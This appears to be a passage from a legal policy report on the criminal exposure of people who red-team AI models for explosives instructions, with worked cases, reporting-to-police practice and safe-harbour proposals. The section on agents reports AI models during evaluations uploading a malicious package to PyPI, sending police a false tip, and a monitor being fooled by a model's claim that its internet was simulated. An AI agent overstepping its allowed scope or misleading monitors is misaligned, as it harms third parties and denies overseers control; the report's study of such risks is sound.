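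Ofcom considers a reasonable excuse unlikely if someone has posted information useful to a terrorist where the general public can see it. It gives bomb-making manuals as an example of illegal content. An excuse is possible in a closed group, but the service needs "positive evidence" that the use is journalistic or academic and that access is effectively limited.

The UK rule is stricter than the EU regulation, which expressly exempts material published for research. If a paper includes complete instructions, a platform could lawfully leave it online in the EU but have to remove it in the UK. A paper that contains only scores and properly redacted examples should be lawful in both.

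Ofcom also treats a link to such information, or directions for finding it, as potentially illegal. So a published paper should leave out a grader's list of public sources, even though the list is useful for export rules.

Moderators have to make these decisions quickly and often with little context. VOX-Pol's *The UK’s Online Safety Act and ‘Terrorist Content’* cites a man convicted under section 58 over a list of fitness exercises, in a case where the additional context mattered. If context can make an ordinary exercise plan illegal, a moderator may struggle to recognise that an alarming paper is lawful.

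#### An example

Suppose a German university team posts a benchmark paper on a public code-sharing site. The appendix contains three answers about explosives, with every useful detail removed. An automatic filter flags the appendix. A moderator who is not an explosives expert then mistakes it for a manual and removes the whole paper.

The team can complain, but the site can, under its own terms of service, refuse to restore the paper even if it accepts that the paper is lawful. Ofcom cannot force a company to carry content it does not want.

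An authority in another EU country could also order the removal. The team would then have 48 hours to ask the authority in the country where the site has its main EU base or legal representative to review the order. That authority would have 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly broke the rules, so the paper could be offline for about five days even if the team won. The team could also go to court, which would probably take longer.

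The team can publish the appendix of examples as a separate file, so that the results stay available if the appendix is removed by mistake. It should explain the paper's purpose and redactions on the first page and keep another copy in the university's archive.

### How much should testers publish?

Researchers who favour fuller publication argue that others cannot check a result from a score alone. OpenAI's grading errors support this argument, because OpenAI found them only by reading the answers. But most readers could not tell whether a bomb recipe would work, so printing it would barely help them check the result. A second explosives expert could check the answers privately.

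But the author usually chooses who gets that private access and may turn away a sceptic. It would be better for a body outside the team, such as a university committee, to decide on requests and publish how many it refused. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping enough information for an audit while handling sensitive outputs carefully. The scores, grading rules and deletion records can often be enough for an audit after the team has deleted the answers.

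Publication can also push developers to fix faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* notes that organisations have strong reasons not to share their findings. A developer that expects a report to stay private may put off an expensive fix. But naming the model and its failure rate creates most of the same pressure as publishing the instructions it generated. GAO's anonymous labels limited this pressure because readers could not tell which company had which fault.

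People who want to publish less worry most about helping attackers. Even if the information is already online, as their critics usually reply, a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard can save an attacker time. The 2022 paper also acknowledged that red-team data can be used to train either a safer model or a more harmful one.

The case for keeping a prompt secret weakens once the developer has fixed the fault and other developers have had time to check their own models. Researchers can then publish more about the technique, provided the old model is no longer available and the prompt does not contain dangerous information. A fix makes much less difference to the case for withholding complete bomb-making instructions, because the instructions would still work after the model stopped producing them.

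## Four worked cases, and what happens when a test goes wrong

The four testers below are invented. All of them are honest and all have a dated test plan, but they work in different places and handle the model's answers differently. The ratings estimate how exposed each would be if the authorities investigated:

- **Low:** an element of the offence is missing, or an exception clearly applies.
- **Moderate:** the conduct probably fits an offence, so the tester relies on a defence or on an unsettled reading of the law.
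- **High:** the conduct fits an offence and the available defence is weak.

The chance that a prosecutor would actually bring a charge is smaller in every case.

### A developer's employee in California

A red-teamer at an AI company tests a model before its release, using the company's accounts and server. She obtains 20 complete answers, one of which describes a military explosive charge. She shows them to a grader who works for the company and is a US citizen. The company publishes only the scores.

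Her exposure is low for all four acts. Section 842(p) does not punish obtaining or keeping instructions. Showing them to the grader may count as distribution, but she does not intend violence and knows of nobody who does. She should still check California law.

If the grader were a German citizen without US permanent residency, showing him the answer about the military charge would probably be an export to Germany, and the company would need a licence. Without one, her exposure for sharing the answer would rise to high, because civil export penalties do not depend on fault.

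### An independent tester in London

A freelance programmer downloads an open-weight model onto his laptop, runs 200 prompts and keeps 12 complete answers in an encrypted folder. An explosives engineer grades four of them on the programmer's screen. The programmer sends the prompts and scores to the model's developer, publishes the scores on his blog and deletes the answers a week later.

His exposure is moderate once he saves the first usable answer, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act does not require a terrorist purpose. He would struggle to call the work academic, so he needs the general defence of reasonable excuse. That defence is good on these facts, but a jury would decide whether to accept it. Sharing and publishing add little risk, since the engineer has his own excuse for looking and the blog contains no instructions.

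The deletion date matters most here. If police found the 12 answers a year later in a backup he had knowingly kept, his excuse would probably no longer apply, and his legal exposure for storing them would be high. Even if he deleted them on time, a prosecutor could still charge him for the weeks he had them, but would have to disprove a much stronger excuse.

### A German university team under contract

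A developer in Berlin pays a university team to test its model. The team keeps the model's answers on a university server, sends six of them to the developer's engineers and later publishes a paper with redacted examples.

Legal exposure is low for all four acts. The team has no terrorist plan, and the exceptions for research and professional duties in section 91 of the Criminal Code should together cover the email and the paper.

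Suppose, however, that the team's explosives expert notices a mistake in one answer and writes in the correct method before sending it. The expert has arguably given instruction that section 40 of the Weapons Act bans, and neither the research purpose nor the developer's contract provides an exception. Exposure for sharing would rise only to moderate, because a court might decide that correcting a colleague's file is not instruction.

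### An international team with a shared drive

A research group has members in Paris, London, San Francisco and Auckland. The Paris member runs the test and puts the unredacted log, with 40 usable answers, in an online folder that all four can open.

The Paris member faces the greatest legal exposure for sharing the answers. The upload is deliberate distribution, and the French offence does not require a violent purpose. The article exempts distribution to "professionals", but the other three are AI researchers and may not qualify. If any answer describes a military explosive, the upload may also need an export licence.

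The colleagues can become legally exposed with little action of their own. If the folder is copied automatically to the London member's laptop, she possesses the log once she knows what kind of information it contains. If she opens it in a browser instead, she probably views it over the internet, which section 58 also covers. The defence for academic research may protect her. The Auckland member has no such defence, and he could commit New Zealand's basic possession offence before opening a copied file if the censor would class it as objectionable. The San Francisco member faces little legal risk from receiving the log.

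If the Paris member had redacted the log before uploading it, replacing the 40 answers with scores and short descriptions, exposure for sharing it and for storing the shared copies would have been low in all four countries. A password would not have had the same effect, because the people whose access creates the problem would have had the password. If the folder's link worked for anyone who had it, a prosecutor could also argue that the Paris member had published the log to an "undetermined public", which carries a higher maximum sentence.

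| Tester | Producing | Storing | Sharing | Publishing | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee, California | Low | Low | Low | Low | The grader is a foreign national: sharing becomes high |
| Independent tester, London | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | He knowingly keeps a backup for a year: storing becomes high |
| University team, Germany | Low | Low | Low | Low | The expert corrects an answer: sharing becomes moderate |
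| International team, shared drive | Low in Paris | Low in Paris and San Francisco, moderate in London, high in Auckland | High for the Paris member | None while only members have access | Someone redacts the log before the upload: sharing and the shared copies become low |

### When a developer reports a tester to the police

The first sign that a test has gone wrong may be an ended chat, an account that has stopped working, or a visit from the police. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence. It may also pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

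OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when an automatic system flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not report most bans to the police, so a tester's suspension does not mean that the police know.

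In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive later apologised, the broadcaster DW reported. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had made its reporting criteria more flexible some months before the letter and would now report the same account. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done.

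Looser criteria make a mistaken report about a red-teamer more likely. A tester playing an attacker may type the sort of statement reviewers look for. Using a fictional town and building as the target would make the threat less credible without spoiling most tests.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not say how many led to arrests or which countries received them (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how often it reports people by mistake, or whether it has ever reported a tester. OpenAI's first six-monthly safety report, due in early 2027, may provide more detail, but the company has not promised to publish those figures.

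Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry, and the farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A red-teamer's messages could look equally bad on their own, so the tester needs a separate copy of the whole exchange, with any complete instructions redacted.

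Anthropic also reports some users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026), a consultant, describes two such reports within about six weeks. One user had said he planned to kill Anthropic's chief executive, and later told a newspaper he was joking. Police had not arrested him by early September. The other, a woman in Florida, had written that she would attack a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary, but prosecutors charged her with a felony. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published its threshold for calling the police. Neither user was a red-teamer, but both cases show that an innocent explanation may come only after the report.

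US and Canadian law allow companies to disclose user data in an emergency but do not require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Lawsuits are pushing companies to report more. Jung (2026), in a Korean column on AI and the law, counts 37 suits by people affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting and one by British Columbia's government. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police. No court has decided whether it had a duty to do so, but a company facing these claims has good reason to report a doubtful case.

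If a developer closes a tester's account during an explosives test, the tester should stop testing and not open another account, since a new account would look like evasion. The tester should then suspend all scheduled data deletion and call a lawyer. If the developer gave permission for the test, its named contact can confirm the arrangement to its safety team and, if necessary, to the police.

A tester without permission can appeal against the ban, but winning the appeal would not withdraw a police report. In the UK, the lawyer should read the appeal before the tester sends it, because a sentence such as "I still have all the answers" is evidence of possession. The lawyer can offer investigators the test plan and the redacted log, then arrange how to hand over any complete answers.

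Even if the developer reports nothing, investigators can ask it for a tester's chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of accounts, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

### When stored outputs leak

A leak may show up as an unfamiliar name in the access log, a missing laptop or a message from someone who has read the file. The tester should first cut off access by closing links and changing passwords, while keeping the logs that show who opened what. The tester should then work out which answers got out, because the police may need to be called if usable instructions leaked, whereas a leaked table of scores is embarrassing.

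If the text is on a public site, the tester should send the host the page's address and ask for the text to be removed. Attaching the text would create another copy. Known recipients should delete the file and confirm this in writing. The developer should hear about any leaked prompts so that it can block them quickly.

An accidental leak is unlikely to be a distribution offence in the United States or France, because the tester had neither a violent purpose nor an intention to distribute. British prosecutors could allege reckless distribution of a terrorist publication, but they would have to show that the tester knew of the risk.

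The position changes once the tester knows about the leak. A tester who discovers that strangers can open a folder, and leaves it open until Monday, can no longer call the weekend's downloads an accident. If a recipient has mentioned an attack, the tester also has knowledge that matters under paragraph (B) of section 842(p), and must not send that person anything more. In the UK, a person who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism commits a separate offence if they fail, without reasonable excuse, to tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable.

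If the file names testers or graders, UK and EU data-protection law may also require the organisation to tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak. If the answers contain controlled technical data, a foreign download may break US export rules even though nobody intended it. Both US export agencies treat prompt voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency, so the organisation should ask an export lawyer about disclosure in the first few days.

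### When an agent publishes the text

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing websites and submitting forms. If a red team asks an agent with internet access to research explosive devices, the agent could post its notes on a public site without being asked. No such incident involving explosives appears to be public, but Anthropic's recent disclosures show that agents under test have put other material on real websites.

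On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and fifteen systems installed it. According to the test instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

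A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a tip from an imaginary witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

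This kind of failure may go unnoticed. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. It also found that one type of monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. A red team should therefore check its outbound network traffic as well as the agent's written account of its actions.

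If an agent has posted instructional material, a person should end the run and cut the connection. The agent should not do the cleanup, since it could post more. The team should save the transcript, record the address and time of the post, and ask the host to remove it. The team should also tell anyone affected the same day, even if the technical review has only started. The first notice need only include what appeared, where and when. The team can then search its other runs for similar posts.

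The tester did not choose to publish, so the American and French offences again fit poorly. Recklessness is harder to rule out in the UK. After Anthropic's disclosures, a professional who gives an agent open internet access and asks it for bomb-making instructions may struggle to deny knowing that it might post them. A prosecutor would still have to prove what that tester knew, and that the risk was unjustified.

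Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out precautions for cybersecurity tests that would suit explosives tests too. The agent has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every test. Testers state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the connection that may turn out to be false. A monitor follows the agent's actions and stops the run if they go outside the agreed scope. Most explosives tests could go further and give the agent saved copies of web pages, which it can read but can't post to. By October, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

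### Has anyone prosecuted a red-teamer?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone prosecuting a red-teamer for AI-generated explosives instructions in any country discussed here. Several organisations have openly published tests that could have produced such material, apparently without facing charges. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as teenagers planning attacks, including religious bombings, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Tech Against Terrorism published its benchmark from London, where section 58 applies.

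Some testers already treat explosives and other violent content as legally safer than sexual images of children. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* made 420 attempts to get harmful content from four chatbots, covering six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill. It left out child sexual abuse material because of that material's legal status. That choice makes sense in Canada, but a British team could not rely on the same distinction because of section 58.

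The lack of prosecutions is fairly reassuring in the United States, where it is expected because an honest tester lacks the required mental element. It is much less reassuring in the UK, because the conduct can fit section 58 and the tester depends on a defence that no court appears to have applied to AI red-teaming. There may have been no charges because prosecutors consider such cases pointless, because few testers keep complete answers, or because police have not come across the ones who do.

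Nobody knows how many people have kept usable instructions from an AI test, so nobody can calculate the risk of prosecution. Even if 100 British testers had kept them and none had been charged, there would be room for doubt. If each had an independent 3% chance of prosecution, the probability of seeing no charges would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that record would only just rule out a 3% risk at the usual 5% threshold.

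Court records also omit investigations that end without a charge, during which a tester may lose every computer for months. British prosecutors could bring a section 58 case years from now over answers a tester is keeping today.

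## Proposals for a safe harbour that would cover explosives testing

The freelance programmer in London has a good defence under section 58, but he cannot know before he starts whether a jury would accept it. Parliament could give him more certainty by writing an exception for AI testing into the offence, extending the technology testing defence to terrorism offences, or letting a police or security body issue permits. Prosecutors could publish a policy on when they would not bring charges. Parliament could also leave the law alone, on the view that it already protects honest testers.

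Nobody appears to have proposed any of the four changes specifically for explosives testing. But campaigners, companies and governments have proposed similar protections for AI research in general, for computer security and for work on child sexual abuse material.

### A research exception in the offence

Section 58 already treats academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Parliament could add "testing the safety of an AI system" to that list. A company employee or a freelancer would then no longer have to argue that the work was academic, and the jury would not have to decide whether testing was a good enough reason to have the instructions. The best argument for this design is that testers would not have to apply for permission, so they could start on the day a developer releases a new model. Germany's exceptions for research and professional duties work similarly.

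The most developed American proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a plan for Congress published in June 2024 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre were among the researchers behind that year's voluntary safe-harbour proposal. They argued that voluntary promises would not be enough, because several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter that March asking for a safe harbour.

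The plan has two parts:

- Congress would extend a proposed safe harbour for research on social media, in section 9 of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to research on generative AI platforms.
- The Defense Department would expand its bug bounty programme for AI models, which covers only security flaws, to include "unsafe model behaviors".

Neither part appears to have become law, and the version of the platform bill that the proposal would have amended lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

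The plan does not mention explosives. An expanded bounty could reward a tester for finding that a chatbot explains bomb-making, which is clearly unsafe behaviour, but it would not give the tester a legal defence. The legal risks that Klyman and colleagues describe come from companies' terms of service, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and copyright law. To protect explosives testers, Congress would also have to name section 842(p) and the export rules.

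Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and has no general defence for good-faith research. On 9 December 2026, Security Minister Dan Jarvis launched a plan of more than 40 measures and promised computer security researchers a legal defence, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Most of the plan depends on a bill that the government has not yet published, so nobody outside government can check who would qualify.

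Even a generous version would be a defence only to a charge about access to a computer, so it would not protect the London programmer, who runs the model on his own laptop. It would help explosives testers mainly as a precedent, because ministers would have accepted that good-faith researchers need a defence in the statute itself.

### A defence for testers authorised by the state

Extending the technology testing defence to terrorism offences would let testers know before they start whether they are legally protected. It would also let the state control who holds explosives instructions and for how long. The defence already covers one kind of dangerous text, manuals on abusing children.

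The UK government does not appear to have proposed extending its scheme to explosives testing, and it was cautious even about the testers it already planned to authorise. It kept a power to make breaking the conditions of authorisation a crime, because the material is sensitive and a tester might fail "substantially" to follow the safety rules. It said it was also exploring other ways to manage that risk. An explosives scheme would need similar conditions.

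In the United States, companies and researchers that test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material have no federal protection, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The article suggests that federal authorities could create a safe harbour for this testing. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, who has co-written a report on the subject, argues that the government should encourage companies to make widely used models as safe as they can.

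A Senate bill from John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, would create a voluntary framework limiting the liability of companies that find and remove child sexual abuse material from their AI training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. Cornyn said the aim was to reduce the risk of AI platforms "unintentionally enabling the creation of new content", the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports. The bill covers material found in training data, so a red team that creates new material by prompting a model would need a different protection.

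It is not clear whether any member of Congress has introduced a bill in 2026 to protect people who test AI for weapons content. The closest is a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents", including the weaponisation of a system by a foreign adversary, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a programme could test AI for explosives instructions, but it would not by itself protect anyone outside it.

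### A permit from a police or security body

Parliament could instead let a specialist body, such as a counter-terrorism police unit, approve individual projects. The body would understand explosives better than a minister's office, and it could limit the number of complete answers, name the people who may read them and set a date for deleting them. This design would do the most to prevent mistaken arrests, because the body could also keep a register of approved projects. If a developer reported a tester who had typed an invented threat, officers could look up the project before searching anyone's home.

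The nearest existing models are the exemptions granted by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and New Zealand's censor. Britain would need a new Act to let the police grant similar exemptions.

The same police force might end up licensing testers and investigating them. It might also be slow to approve a test of a chatbot that the police use. A right of appeal and a short deadline for decisions would reduce both problems.

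US Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply to have regulations modified or waived if the rules impeded their work, with a White House office coordinating the requests, according to *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI ‘sandbox’ bill creating safe harbor* (Mitchell, 2025). On that description, the bill might help a developer that needs relief from export regulations, but it would not help with section 842(p), which is a criminal statute rather than a regulation. OpenAI's 2025 request for export authorisations in "other sensitive domains" seems to be the closest anyone has come to requesting a permit that could cover explosives, but it was limited to export law.

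### A prosecution policy

Prosecutors can publish a policy without waiting for legislation, and they can apply it to a hobbyist as easily as to a university. HackerOne has pushed the US Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy on good-faith security research applies to AI systems, CyberScoop reports. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the existing policy had made security researchers comfortable doing their testing. The department may be receptive, since its computer-crime section endorsed the copyright exemption for AI research that the Copyright Office later refused. But both the policy and HackerOne's request concern hacking law rather than explosives law.

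A policy would be more valuable in England and Wales, where a section 58 prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Assisted suicide provides a precedent, because prosecuting it also requires the Director's consent. In *Purdy* (2009), the House of Lords ordered the Director to publish the factors that would count for and against a prosecution, and the Director published the final policy in 2010. A policy on AI testing could list factors such as a dated plan, a small number of complete answers, prompt reporting to the developer and deletion on time. Nobody appears to have asked the Director for such a policy.

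The policy would not guarantee testers immunity from prosecution. In *Pretty* (2001), the House of Lords held that the Director of Public Prosecutions could not promise someone immunity before they acted. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland would not have to follow the policy.

### No change

The argument for leaving the law alone is strongest in the United States, where the mental element in section 842(p) already protects honest testers. A badly drafted safe harbour could make testers worse off. If Congress protected only registered researchers, a prosecutor might suggest to a jury that an unregistered tester had something to hide.

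Supporters of this view in Britain could cite *R v AY*, which allows a jury to consider the tester's purpose, and the requirement for the Director's consent. But the lack of prosecutions is not a reliable guide to the law's effect, because court records don't include tests that people decided not to run. Klyman and colleagues say that much of the published research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the legal or personal risk.

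For explosives, the United States therefore needs clearer export rules more than a new criminal defence. Britain has a stronger case for change, because section 58 applies even to people with no bad purpose.

### Would the designs work?

The London programmer is a useful test of each design because he has no university, employer or permission behind him.

| Design | Backers so far, and for what | Would it cover the London programmer? | Storage and publication |
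|---|---|---|---|
| Research exception | Klyman and colleagues, for AI research; UK ministers, for computer security | Yes, if it depends on the work and not the employer | Could cover both, within limits written into the offence |
| Defence for state-authorised testers | UK government, for sexual images and related material | Probably not | Probably storage, but not publication |
| Police or security permit | Germany, for weapons; New Zealand, for banned publications | Only if the body accepts individual applicants | Whatever the permit allows |
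| Prosecution policy | HackerOne, for AI security research | Yes, if he meets the published factors | Could set different factors for each, but would not bind a court |
| No change | No organised campaign apparent | He relies on reasonable excuse | Same as now |

#### Who counts as a researcher?

A law can define researchers by who they are or by what they do. A list of approved organisations is easy for the police to check, but it leaves out good researchers elsewhere. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, assassinations and biological weapons. Such a company is not obviously academic, and British police would give little weight to a Chinese developer's permission. If its staff kept usable attack instructions in Britain, they would probably depend on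 the general defence of reasonable excuse.

A definition based on conduct would serve such a company better. It could require a written plan, a test designed to avoid harm and a report to someone who can fix the fault. A court would still have to decide whether the tester had met those conditions, so it would give less certainty than a list.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for an independent clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators, help fund them and assign them to audits. If a criminal defence recognised that accreditation, a small firm could qualify for it without being well known or having a contract with a developer. The proposal covers only the quality and independence of audits, so the legal protection would have to be added separately.

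#### Could an attacker claim to be testing?

Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway and a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. This argument is persuasive for the flaws, which the developer can repair, but less so for explosives instructions, which remain dangerous after the repair and which an attacker could keep while claiming to be a researcher.

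The law could make it harder for someone planning an attack to claim they were testing by requiring testers to file their plan with an independent body before the first prompt. Few people planning an attack would send an official their name and the subject of their prompts. Anyone who did could still be prosecuted, because the protection should end if the prosecution proves a violent purpose. Filing a plan should not be the only route to a defence, because a tester who made an honest mistake with the paperwork would then be worse off than under section 58 today.

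#### Are independent testers shut out?

State authorisation is the design most likely to exclude independent red-teamers, because the government would probably approve only a few organisations. If those were mostly developers and their contractors, the public would learn about a model's faults mainly from people its developer pays.

A permit scheme could do better if it accepted individuals with a sponsor, such as a university or an accredited laboratory. It should not require the developer's agreement or notify the developer in advance, since either would rule out an unannounced test like GAO's. The permit body should also publish how many independent applicants it refuses.

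#### Does protection extend beyond the first answer?

A safe harbour is useful under section 58 only if it covers both producing the model's answer and storing it for long enough to grade it and report the fault.

A US bill on child sexual abuse material shows how a legislature might limit that protection. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would shield "approved vendors" from civil claims and criminal charges when they store such material for law enforcement agencies. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, a vendor must meet security requirements and have a contract with the agency. The bill went from the Senate to the House in May 2026.

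A protection for those who store material for the police would not cover a red team, but a legislature could adapt the idea by approving a few secure stores for explosives outputs. The tester would transfer the complete answers to a store, keep only the scores and redacted examples, and let graders read the answers on the store's system. This would remove many copies from laptops and shared drives. It would also gather the most dangerous answers from many tests in each store, so the stores would need deletion dates.

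A safe harbour should also cover sharing complete instructions with a named grader and the developer, but there is little reason to extend it to publishing them.

### Proposals to create new liability

Legislators in London and Washington have put more effort into making AI companies liable for what their models do than into these protections, which remain mostly ideas.

#### The Lords' chatbot offence

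In March 2026, the House of Lords voted for a group of amendments on AI chatbots proposed by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer. One would have made it a crime to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or "tactics or target selection" for it. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to make one public without first acting on a risk.

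Kidron relied on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests of ten chatbots. In the Lords debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she said that a chatbot that would help plan a shooting was at least as likely to help someone place a bomb.

The amendment could have caught some people who do this testing. It did not mention the accused's purpose or include a research exception. A tester who only typed prompts would not have been caught, but a red team that removed a model's safeguards and gave colleagues access might have "made available" a prohibited chatbot. The amendment would also have required developers to test for terrorism content without protecting staff who obtained such content.

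Ministers preferred a power to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act by regulation. Sarah Jones, the Home Office minister, told the House of Commons that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law and could reach companies abroad. She also said the Lords' version would miss some image generators and AI toys. Kidron had objected that the power was so broad that nobody could tell which services it would eventually cover. She had also objected that the existing enforcement process had produced only one fine, of £55,000.

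Law firms give different accounts of what happened next. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describe a new offence of making available a chatbot that produces prohibited content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes only the power to make regulations, and Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists new offences for image generators but none for chatbots.

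The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* supports Stephenson Harwood and Osborne Clarke's reading. Ministers asked the Commons to reject the Lords' chatbot amendments and offered instead to report to Parliament on their progress with the regulations. Section 249 of the Act requires that report, and Parliament would have had little reason to enact this substitute if it had kept the offence. Testers and developers should therefore not plan around the crime that Wiggin and Clyde & Co describe.

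The power in section 248 lets ministers extend duties to AI services outside the UK and exempt particular kinds of service. Ministers could exempt a closed research service from those duties, but not from section 58. Companies that break the Online Safety Act can face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood.

#### The Senate's liability bills

The American proposals followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product and that companies that make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it.

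The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 describes two main tests for civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

Neither test covers a chatbot that explains bomb-making. A red-teamer who runs an agent during an explosives test could still count as its operator, so the bill would matter if the agent broke into a website while looking for information.

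Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which does not depend on fault. Most Republicans on the subcommittee put more weight on competing with China, according to Roll Call, and President Trump had just announced safety commitments from AI companies that he called "morally binding". The bill therefore faces opposition from much of Hawley's own party.

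Hawley's GUARD Act has gone further, passing the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. A chatbot that answers a teenager's question about explosives has not necessarily solicited violence, so the bill would cover only some of the failures that explosives testers look for.

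These bills could change how developers treat red-team reports. If liability depends on what a company actually knew, each report is evidence against it, and its lawyers may prefer not to receive one. Under a "should have known" test or strict liability, a company gains much less by avoiding reports and has more reason to pay for tests. It would also have more reason to control who runs the tests and who sees the results, so independent testers need protection that does not depend on the developer.
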